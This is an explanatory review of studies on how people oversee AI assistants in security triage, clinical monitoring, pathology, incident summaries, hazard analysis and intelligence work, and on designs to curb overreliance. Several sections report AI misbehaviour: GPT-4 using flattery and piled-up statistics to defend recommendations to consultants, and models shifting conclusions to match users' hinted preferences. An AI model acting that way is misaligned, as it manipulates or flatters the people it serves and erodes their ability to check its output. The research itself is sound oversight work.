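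When announcing the agent's general release, Microsoft said that it had "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" but did not mention that the figure was per minute of analysts' time. The share of attacks found rose much less, from 79% to 88%, and only if the agent made no mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, they will find about 70% of all attacks, fewer than the control group found unaided. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the loss at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and he infers that analysts saved time without losing protection. The trial was too small to show that, or to answer one of his own questions, which was whether the share of attacks found would stay within about 3 points of manual work.

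Reviewing harmless verdicts also did more good than Bono's conclusion suggests. Even with the misleading label, 54% of analysts caught the planted attack. His table gives the time per email in seconds, but the figures only make sense as minutes, so reviewing 20 emails marked harmless would take about 36 minutes. At the trial's error rate, analysts would spend a little over an hour and raise about five false alarms for each attack they caught. If only 1% of harmless verdicts were wrong, they would spend between five and six hours and raise about 26 false alarms per attack. A bank might accept that workload, but a small team with a thousand reports a week would not have time for it.

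If nobody reviews these verdicts, something else has to catch the agent's misses. A later defence might detect an intruder using the stolen password, or another employee might report the same email. A team could also check a random sample of closed emails. The reviewers should probably not see the agent's verdict, since analysts who didn't see it caught 83% of the planted attacks. Bono's trial tested none of these measures.

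Some of the product's built-in follow-up isn't an independent check. An automated investigation searches for similar threats, but Microsoft says it starts from the agent's own output. Microsoft also says the agent has since become a broader product, the *Security Alert Triage Agent*, which handles identity and cloud alerts as well. According to its documentation, the agent can learn from analysts' corrections, though currently only for email and collaboration alerts. But analysts who open only the "malicious" verdicts will mostly correct false alarms.

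Another option is to lower the agent's threshold for calling an email malicious. A participant in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security practitioners' views, argued that language models should lean towards false positives. Participants worried more about overreliance than about models making things up, and their main fear was that an analyst would dismiss an attack that the model had missed. A lower threshold would send more of the doubtful emails to people, who in Bono's trial seemed to judge "malicious" verdicts more independently, but it would also reduce the time saved.

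### Averages that hide failures

Nurses who monitor patients remotely have a similar sorting problem, since they must decide who is about to need emergency care. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past intensive care cases each. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. The experimental condition determined whether they also saw an AI's prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI highlights of the relevant data, both or neither.

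*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, reports that the most accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 53% to 67%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by 96% to 120%. The researchers measured performance by how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100% means that participants were more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger.

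The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions made participants get those cases wrong. A hospital that tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might have expected the nurses to catch these mistakes. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and highlighting the data made little difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Follow-up analyses suggest that people could not reliably tell when the prediction was wrong, in which case telling them to be more careful would do little good. The researchers don't think that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

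Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. They have people work with the AI on cases where it performs well, poorly and somewhere in between, and look at the results for each kind of case separately. A simplified calculation shows why separating the results matters. Suppose accurate predictions improve performance by 60% and misleading ones worsen it by 108%. If 5% of predictions are misleading, the average is still a gain of about 52%, and it stays positive until more than a third are misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average might buy the system without learning that nurses could not recover from its mistakes.

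The method's developers, who have an interest in promoting it, admit that it needs expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They also warn that fixing the failures a test reveals is not enough, because any test will miss others. Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, too few to show how qualified staff would perform.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people, most of them pathologists with over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. With the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds.

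For one common DNA test, however, the estimate only has to show whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. On that question, 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI changed from right to wrong in line with its advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but the changes in line with its advice introduced slightly more errors at the threshold than they corrected.

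Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates vary a good deal, and the same pathologist may say 26% one day and 24% two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues had no comparison group that did the task twice without AI, so they couldn't measure how often this happened. Pathologists made 19 right-to-wrong changes both with and without the time limit, but time pressure made the resulting estimates worse. They were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

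Researchers can easily miss such failures if they don't include cases where the AI is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with security experience to investigate two simulated alerts with or without Dropzone AI's product (*Beyond the Hype*, 2025). It scored their work against experts' model answers. Those who used the product were 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. Their investigations also stayed more complete on the second alert, when those working manually had begun to tire.

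The gain in accuracy is less clear. A Cloud Security Alliance (2025) press release reports a gain of 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%, relative gains of 13% and 5%. The figures may come from different measures.

Dropzone AI supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content. AI assistance plausibly makes investigations faster and more thorough, especially for people who otherwise have to gather the evidence by hand. But people can be just as confident when they accept a wrong answer, so the two groups' similar confidence is not evidence against overreliance as a source of the gains, although Virtualization Review treats it as such. Bono's trial would also have looked better without the planted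 errors.

### Are experts harder to mislead?

Many experiments on automation bias use people recruited online, who may not care much about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. A few studies found bias among such experts, but the evidence was much weaker.

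Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little reason to check an AI's advice because they earn more by finishing quickly. A larger experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gives this some support. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Those who liked AI also corrected fewer errors.

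But there were only thirteen studies, and they differed in their tasks, systems and participants. In addition, the survey's breakdown of the nine studies that found bias adds up to ten, not nine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared two groups on the same task. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to compare its wings and tail with a guide. After they answered, they usually received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. Chance determined whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

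After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The difference may partly reflect skill or effort. In practice rounds without a time limit, cadets got 77% of the answers right and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a short practice session is a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers, mostly men, who took part three years later than the public. Their military and AI training was not assigned at random, so the experiment cannot show that training made the difference. The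 cadets made the mistake only 20 times, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

The task had two possible answers and the AI's advice was right about half the time, so anyone who could do the task at all would have done best to ignore the advice. Real assistants are usually right, and rejecting their advice can also be deadly. The researchers give the example of the USS Vincennes crew, who shot down an airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at about the same rate, around 45%. But the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who kept their first answer because it was already right, so it is a poor measure of algorithm aversion. The design also could not measure omission errors, because participants always answered before the AI did.

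Experts who follow less bad advice may simply be following less advice of any kind, so counting only the bad advice people follow doesn't show whether experts are better at telling good advice from bad. Rosbach and colleagues reported that more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight overall. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice, while novices followed even poor advice. It also cites a finding that experienced radiologists who dismissed an AI's advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

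Years in a profession may also be a poor guide to skill at a particular task. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts did. He thinks this is because junior staff spend more of their day on reported emails. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

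*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports some evidence of vigilance from a security centre that used an AI assistant on live alerts. On seven tickets, the assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts. Each time, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. In one case, the assistant was clearly wrong, because the alert linked to documentation about a piece of malware and the assistant reported that malware as if it were on the computer. The analyst's rejection of that verdict fits Bono's finding about "malicious" verdicts. But a count of disagreements misses the more dangerous error, in which the assistant calls an attack harmless and the analyst agrees.

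Expertise probably helps, especially when people care about the result and can check the evidence themselves, but Bono's trial is the best reason not to depend on it. His participants were professionals paid to do a common security task, with an accurate warning about the agent's errors, and many still missed the attack. Unlike at work, they didn't know the company whose emails they were reading. Nobody yet knows how much that knowledge would have helped, or whether senior analysts would do better than junior ones. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment that would compare the two groups under time pressure, with and without AI.

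### What an answer key can and cannot measure

Without an answer key, a researcher can count how often people agree with an AI but can't tell whether they should have. Bono's aware group agreed with "not malicious" labels more often than the control group would have, both when the label was right and when it was wrong. He could tell these cases apart only because he knew which emails were malicious. An answer key also lets researchers calculate a break-even point, like the 14 false alarms, and check whether people and an AI do better together than either does alone.

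Building an answer key can leave out the hardest cases. In the live security centre, six of the seven disagreements were judgement calls that could have gone either way. Five were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a signature indicated malware. Anyone building an answer key from these tickets would have to declare one side wrong or drop the tickets. Dropping them makes the experiment cleaner, but it removes the cases in which an analyst can examine all the evidence and still not know whether to accept the AI's verdict.

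The kind of error also matters. Bono's analysts had a complete folder for each email and a label that was either right or wrong, whereas the water operator's summary left out the login. To test how people handle a summary with an omission, researchers would need to record what people looked for as well as whether they accepted the summary.

These experiments are also short. The analysts in Bono's experiment took about an hour to judge 25 emails and encountered two planted errors. At work, an analyst might use an assistant for months between serious mistakes, and a one-hour trial cannot measure whether they would stop opening the folder or forget what an attack looks like in that time.

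Even with a perfect answer key, someone would still have to decide how much each mistake matters. Bono weighted one kind of mistake four times as heavily as the other, and flood planners would have to choose their own weights for flooded streets and needless evacuations.

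## Studies of work that has no answer key

Incident summaries, lists of hazards and assessments of an adversary's plans have no answer key, so researchers who want to know whether AI improves such work have to use other measures. On most of these, work can score somewhat higher by sounding right, which language models are very good at.

### What researchers measure instead

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
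|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | How good a specialist thinks an output is | A well-written output can score highly even if it is wrong |
| Agreement between experts | How often specialists reach the same judgement | Specialists can share a mistake, or disagree when both views are reasonable |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two outputs specialists choose | The better of two outputs may still be unsafe to use |
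| Coverage of a reference list | How many items on an agreed list an output contains | The list may be incomplete, and the score may ignore false items |
| Self-report | What people say about their own work | People can't report mistakes they never noticed |

Expert ratings are less reliable when experts can't recognise a false report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies related to intelligence work that uses public or commercially available information. In one of them, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters, who search for signs of intruders, judged the fake reports true about as often as genuine ones. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but if a model that weak can produce convincing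 fakes, a high rating for a modern model's report is poor evidence that the report is true.

Some researchers replace the expert with software that measures how much wording an AI's report shares with one written by a person. This is cheaper but no safer, since "we found evidence of misuse" and "we found no evidence of misuse" have opposite meanings but differ by one word.

Agreement between experts is also hard to interpret. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 on a scale where 1 means no effect, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread. Nobody knew the true answer, so nobody could say which teams were wrong or whether several answers were defensible.

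### Incident summaries at Google

When security analysts at Google finish an investigation, they write a short summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write these summaries. They chose 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including phishing, malware infections and exposed passwords. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a summary of each incident from the investigation notes. Eighteen Google analysts took part in one or more stages of the study, and 12 of them had over ten years' experience.

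Fifteen analysts read the notes and compared the AI's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. The summaries were labeled A and B in random order. The analysts preferred the human summary 128 times and the AI's 83 times. Much of the difference came from malware incidents, where they chose the human summary 33 times and the AI's 9 times. For the other four kinds of incident, they chose the human summary 95 times and the AI's 74 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

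In 73 of the 211 comparisons, the analysts said the AI's summary was missing information. One summary left out that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had used an exposed key. Others left out what staff had done to fix the problem, or what was on a compromised machine, which affects how serious the incident was.

But the human summaries had gaps too. Analysts credited the AI's summaries with relevant details 87 times, and the human version often lacked those details. The clearer difference was in accuracy. Analysts mentioned factual errors in the AI's summaries 89 times and in the human ones only 9 times. For example, one AI summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it could run, when the malware's first stage had run. Another stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the notes didn't mention.

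The instructions may have caused some of the omissions, because they limited the model to two or three sentences without technical words, which makes a malware infection hard to describe. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence of how current models perform.

These figures count analysts' comments, not the errors in the summaries. Kramer and colleagues sorted the comments without seeing the investigation notes, which were too sensitive to share. The figures therefore omit any error that no analyst noticed. They also omit anything the original investigator overlooked, because the analysts could check the summaries only against that investigator's notes.

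In the next stage, 15 analysts wrote summaries themselves, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. They reported correcting at least minor factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts and adding details to 54. They left about a quarter of the drafts almost unchanged. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance.

Two other analysts then compared the edited summaries with the originals from 2022 and 2023. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons and the original in 17. Kramer and colleagues see this as promising for AI assistance. However, the original authors were finishing real investigations, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the editors had a written list of what makes a good summary and knew they were in a study. The edited summaries were also about 30% longer.

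The analysts had written 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions as the edited ones. Comparing the two sets would have come much closer to isolating the effect of the AI, but the final stage didn't include the summaries written from scratch.

The preferences also cannot show how many of the AI's errors remained after editing. When an analyst left a draft unchanged, the draft may have been accurate or the analyst may have missed a mistake. Bono could distinguish these cases in the Microsoft trial because he had planted the mistakes.

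One analyst in the Google study said that writing the summary made them step back from the details and check that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed each lead far enough. An analyst who edits an AI's draft might produce an equally good summary of an incomplete investigation without making this check.

### Hazard analyses that look complete

Google's analysts could compare each summary with the notes, but an engineer has no such record of every hazard in a new system. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on the idea that accidents often happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the people or machines that control the system. They then ask how each control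 action could be unsafe. At the water utility, for example, the pump controller could raise the chlorine dose unnecessarily, fail to raise it when needed, raise it too late or keep it high for too long.

The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. A language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. If a utility had three controllers with five actions each, the four types of unsafe action would give the model 60 slots to address. Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction", and it does prevent the model from skipping a combination.

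However, the model first has to list the controllers and their actions without such a structure to guide it. If it omits a maintenance contractor who can log in remotely, the tool creates no slots for the contractor, and the engineer sees a table that looks complete.

An AI could make the same mistake in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "no" to each property of a process, such as the flow of chlorine, and asks what could cause each deviation and what its effects might be. An AI could fill in every row of the worksheet and still miss a hazard because nobody had listed the relevant property.

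Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design to see what it would miss. They checked how many of 29 principles for the safe use of such tools the analysis included, such as keeping a record of every call to the model. A stronger pair of models covered 26 of the principles and a weaker pair covered 15. Software scored the analyses by searching for particular wording, and an AI judge used as a cross-check agreed with those scores only modestly (0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The list of principles also came from applying STPA to this kind of tool, so a high score shows that the models can reproduce the results of an earlier analysis, which may itself have missed something.

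Tetteh and colleagues also report that the tool's coverage seemed to jump to the maximum in an early test, but the jump did not recur when they repeated the test with settings that removed random variation.

The researchers also had trouble measuring agreement between models. Their original method reported complete disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. They replaced it with one that counts shared words, but a third method, which compares meanings, gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of item. A claim that two AI analyses "largely agree" therefore means little unless the reader knows the matching method.

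The experiments compared models, instructions and systems, but not engineers working with and without the tool. Wu and colleagues' car safety benchmark had agreed answers, but also tested only models. None of these studies tested Siddique's argument in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI's draft makes engineers overlook hazards. To test it, researchers could remove some known hazards from a draft and count how many the engineers still find.

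### Theories about a terrorist plot

Intelligence analysts have to explain the facts as well as collect them. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. They compared its work with that of novices recruited through Mechanical Turk for a 2019 study. Because the plot was invented, the researchers had a list of the relevant facts and 15 hypotheses that an analyst should consider.

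Li and colleagues used GPT-4 in two ways. In one, it developed hypotheses directly from the documents. In the other, it followed a series of steps and produced intermediate results. They counted how many items on the list each approach covered and how many of those it covered in full detail.

| | Facts covered | Facts in full detail | Hypotheses covered | Hypotheses in full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
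| Novices | 17 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4, working directly | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 9 | 5 | At least 3 | 3 |

When GPT-4 worked directly, it covered more than twice as many hypotheses as the novices but far fewer of the facts. An analyst who received its answer would have plenty of theories and few facts to check them against. Missing detail also makes checking harder. One fact on the list was that a man had deposited cheques drawn on another person's account at a named bank. One of the analyses said only that the two had "financial ties", leaving out the cheques and the bank where an investigator could ask about them.

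This way of scoring also favours a system that guesses freely, because neither measure penalises false hypotheses. A system that proposes fifty hypotheses will probably match more of the list than one that proposes five, but someone then has to investigate all fifty.

Li and colleagues call their results preliminary. The results come from an old model and a single plot, and the human participants were novices rather than intelligence analysts. They suggest that people could gather the facts and let a language model propose explanations, but they didn't test this arrangement. It would let the AI suggest the first explanation the analyst considers.

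### Arguing with the assistant

A reviewer who doubts an AI's conclusion may ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

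When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and added, "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

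The consultants were trying to check GPT-4's answer by asking GPT-4. The extra statistics came from the same model as the recommendation, so they weren't independent support, even though they might look like it. In an article, Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat.

The evidence that GPT-4 produced persuasive replies is stronger than the evidence that those replies changed anyone's mind. The chat logs don't show what a consultant would have decided without GPT-4. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the large amount of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users and lead them to override their own judgement. The range of tactics may also have widened partly because longer conversations give each tactic more chances to appear.

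Downes, a critic of the study, points out that it used OpenAI's 2023 model and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. That doubt affects how to interpret the results, because a good adviser should also defend a sound recommendation. Walsh says that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. But where nobody knows the right answer, a reviewer can't tell whether an assistant that defends its suggestion is right.

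Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. The two figures would be consistent if only 72 of the 244 had tried to validate GPT-4's answers.

Other models have the opposite fault and change their conclusions to suit the user. Allen and Peterson tested 14 models on simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They built the true effect of the mergers into the data, so they knew the correct answer. They added hints about which result the user wanted, without changing the data or the question.

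The models most likely to be right without a hint were often those whose conclusions shifted most when given one. Allen and Peterson offer two possible reasons. A more capable model may be able to produce a wider range of defensible analyses, and so have more ways to reach the answer the user seems to want. It may also be better at inferring what the user wants. The experiment had no human users and covered a single kind of analysis, so the pattern may not hold for security alerts or hazard lists.

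The two findings are compatible because GPT-4 stuck to a recommendation it had already given, whereas Allen and Peterson's models received the hint before they answered. Both behaviours make conversation a poor way to check an assistant, since it may stand by a wrong answer or agree only because it is following the user's lead. If the water operator asks, "This is just a sensor fault, isn't it?", the wording could influence the reply, but it won't change what the access log contains.

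### What practitioners say about their own checking

Interviews can reveal habits that a short experiment would miss. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated overreliance as the greatest risk in almost every interview. Most wanted people to verify a language model's output before it takes effect, and one described experienced colleagues who checked it by hand. But a few admitted they didn't always check it themselves.

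They blamed human factors such as fatigue, time pressure and growing familiarity with the tool. Some also suggested that people feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI. A manager predicted that staff would come to trust the model through everyday use until "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They would then keep skipping it, and the model would make more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

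The manager was predicting this and had not seen it happen. The researchers distinguished between predictions and observations throughout, and many of the safeguards participants described turned out to be ideas rather than current practice. In almost every interview, participants mentioned having the model look up relevant documents before it answers, but only one said they used this method. Almost all agreed that running models on their own premises would easily solve data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their security centres. Their accounts of how carefully their teams check AI output deserve similar caution.

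The interview itself may also have contributed to the high rating for overreliance. The researchers gave participants a list of five risks to rate, including overreliance, and acknowledge that listing the risks may have made them seem more important. They also note that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check, and that the study probably attracted people with a particular interest in language models.

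Even an honest analyst can't say how often they overrely on AI. They may remember skipping a check, but they can't report accepting a wrong answer if they never found out it was wrong. Interviews can therefore show that analysts skip checks and suggest why, but not how many attacks they miss as a result.

Records of what people do avoid some of these problems. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one security centre sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help in understanding what they were looking at, rather than for high-stakes decisions. In 31% of the queries, they wanted to understand a command. But an explanation can still determine a decision. If the model describes a command as routine, the analyst may close the alert without asking whether it is an attack. The queries alone don't show whether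 the analyst checked the explanation first.

Surveys reach more people but have similar limits. Kramer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which linked greater confidence in AI to less self-reported critical thinking. Confidence may well make people think less, but people may also feel more confident about easy tasks, which need less thought, or may have stopped checking because earlier checks found nothing wrong. A survey that asks people how much they thought can't show whether more thought would have revealed a problem.

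Self-reports can also conflict with other measures. After editing AI drafts in the Google study, five analysts thought AI led to better summaries, five thought they wrote better ones from scratch and three saw no difference. But the two outside reviewers preferred the edited summaries 77% of the time. Kramer and colleagues suggest that factual errors may have been rarer or less serious than the analysts feared. Alternatively, the reviewers may have overlooked errors that the analysts had learned to worry about. It is unclear which group was right because nobody counted the errors left in the edited summaries.

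### Do people make better decisions?

A summary or threat report is useful only if it helps someone decide what to do. Yet Palmieri and colleagues write of the 74 studies in their review that "No paper evaluates decision quality outcomes". None of the studies that built AI agents for intelligence work tested whether human oversight of the agents worked, either. Palmieri and colleagues chose the studies by hand rather than through a fully reproducible search, so they may have missed relevant work. But their collection was broad, and the gap is consistent with the other studies described here, which measured documents, models or opinions rather than decisions.

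Good results on easier measures don't fill this gap. In one study in the review, GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, while human experts averaged 72%. Another study tested models on the steps of real threat analysis at Microsoft, where analysts sort through articles, research the important ones and write reports. None of the models wrote acceptable reports on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. Newer models may do better, but a test of factual knowledge wouldn't show whether they do.

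Counting false statements isn't enough to judge this kind of work either. Only one system in the review had a measured rate of made-up or unsupported claims in its intelligence output, which was 4% under favourable conditions. At that rate, a report with 50 claims would contain two such claims on average. Each could be a harmless detail or could lead someone to blame the wrong government for an attack.

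Researchers could study decisions without waiting years for the outcomes. In the Google study, an AI summary left out the finding that investigators saw no sign of anyone using an exposed key. A company lawyer who read it might warn customers about a theft that probably never happened. Researchers could give one group of lawyers that summary and another group the human-written one, ask both whom they would notify, and record who asked to see the investigation notes before deciding.

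## Trials of ways to keep individual judgement active

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance on AI by changing what people see and do before they act on its output. A designer can leave out the AI's verdict, show it only after people have recorded their own, make people stop and think, add challenges to the AI's reasoning, state how uncertain the output is, explain the output, or lay out the evidence for and against several hypotheses. A team can use any of these seven designs on work without known right answers, but testing whether a design improves decisions usually requires tasks that have them. Many of the trials therefore used logic puzzles, pictures of meals and other tasks far from safety or security work.

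### Less reliance or better reliance?

A trial that measures only overreliance can make a harmful design look good, because people may be rejecting more of the AI's good advice as well as the bad. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding form of oversight as one in which people and the AI do better together than either would alone.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how 400 online participants treated good and bad advice. Each participant answered two hard multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right or wrong by chance, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw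 advice in which red and pink highlighting marked the words the model had given a low probability. A fourth read advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Kind of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
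| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and unstated answers both reduced overreliance, but people in those groups also followed less of the good advice. Those drops could be due to chance. If they are real, they matter a great deal when the assistant is usually right. For example, if it is right in 90% of the cases where it disagrees with the user, then in 1,000 such cases highlighting would stop people from accepting bad advice 18 times but lead them to reject good advice 126 times. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if accepting bad advice did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting good advice. For unstated answers, it would have to do more than about four times as much harm.

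Whether a security team should accept that trade depends on the content of the advice. An attacker can get in when analysts accept a false all-clear or reject a correct warning, so a design that makes them doubt all advice could cause the same kind of loss it prevents.

None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the LSAT questions. This is weak evidence, because the trial made many comparisons and each participant saw only two LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

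On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. An analyst who feels surer after one of these steps may therefore be no more likely to be right.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can gather the relevant logs, readings and past cases and leave the conclusion to the person. The case for this design comes from research on older automation. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It found the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. This harm was most likely once the automation moved from gathering and analysing information to selecting the action.

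By that standard, recommending an action ("inspect in the morning") is riskier than offering an analysis ("probable sensor fault"). The boundary between the two is less clear with a language model, because an operator who accepts the diagnosis has little left to decide.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some received advice from a biased AI. They were more likely to make unbiased decisions when the AI described the case than when it told them what to do.

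Adam and colleagues could detect bias without knowing which callers were dangerous. Participants read the same summary, except that it varied whether the man was white or Black and whether he was mentioned as being Muslim. Because the cases were otherwise identical, different decisions revealed bias. Emergency planners could use the same method to look for a known bias in their own AI-assisted decisions, though it would not tell them which decision was right.

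More recently, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (*ContextBuddy*, 2025) built an assistant that learned from simulated analysts which kinds of data help with which network security alerts. In their trial, 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with all the available data and four with only the data the assistant selected. Accuracy was 65% with all the data and 87% with the selected data, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

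Each percentage is based on 52 judgements, so participants gave 11 more correct answers with the selected data. Seven of those were for one type of alert, a false alarm raised by a classifier. Nobody classified these alerts correctly with all the data, while seven of the 13 participants did with the selected data. In a third round, participants could switch between the selection and the full data, and accuracy fell back to 65%. That round always came last, so fatigue may have contributed.

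The trial supports giving novices a well-chosen selection of evidence. It doesn't show what they gain when the AI withholds its conclusion, because the assistant gave no verdict in any of the three rounds. Bo and colleagues' trial comes closer to testing that with advice that left the answer unstated, although that advice still supported a single answer.

Selecting evidence can also cause omission errors. An assistant that leaves the contractor's login out of a list of readings misleads the operator as badly as one that leaves it out of a summary. A utility could reduce this risk with fixed rules, such as always listing every remote login. The main drawback of the design is that a person has to interpret the evidence each time, which loses much of the speed a verdict offers.

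### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the second design, people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, then decide whether to change their minds. Researchers already use this procedure to measure reliance. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of someone, made a prediction and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction and explanation and gave a final answer. A security analyst could similarly write "probably an attack, 60%" before opening the assistant's verdict.

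There is good evidence that reading order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans real Amazon descriptions of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and could contradict each other. After each stage, participants said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

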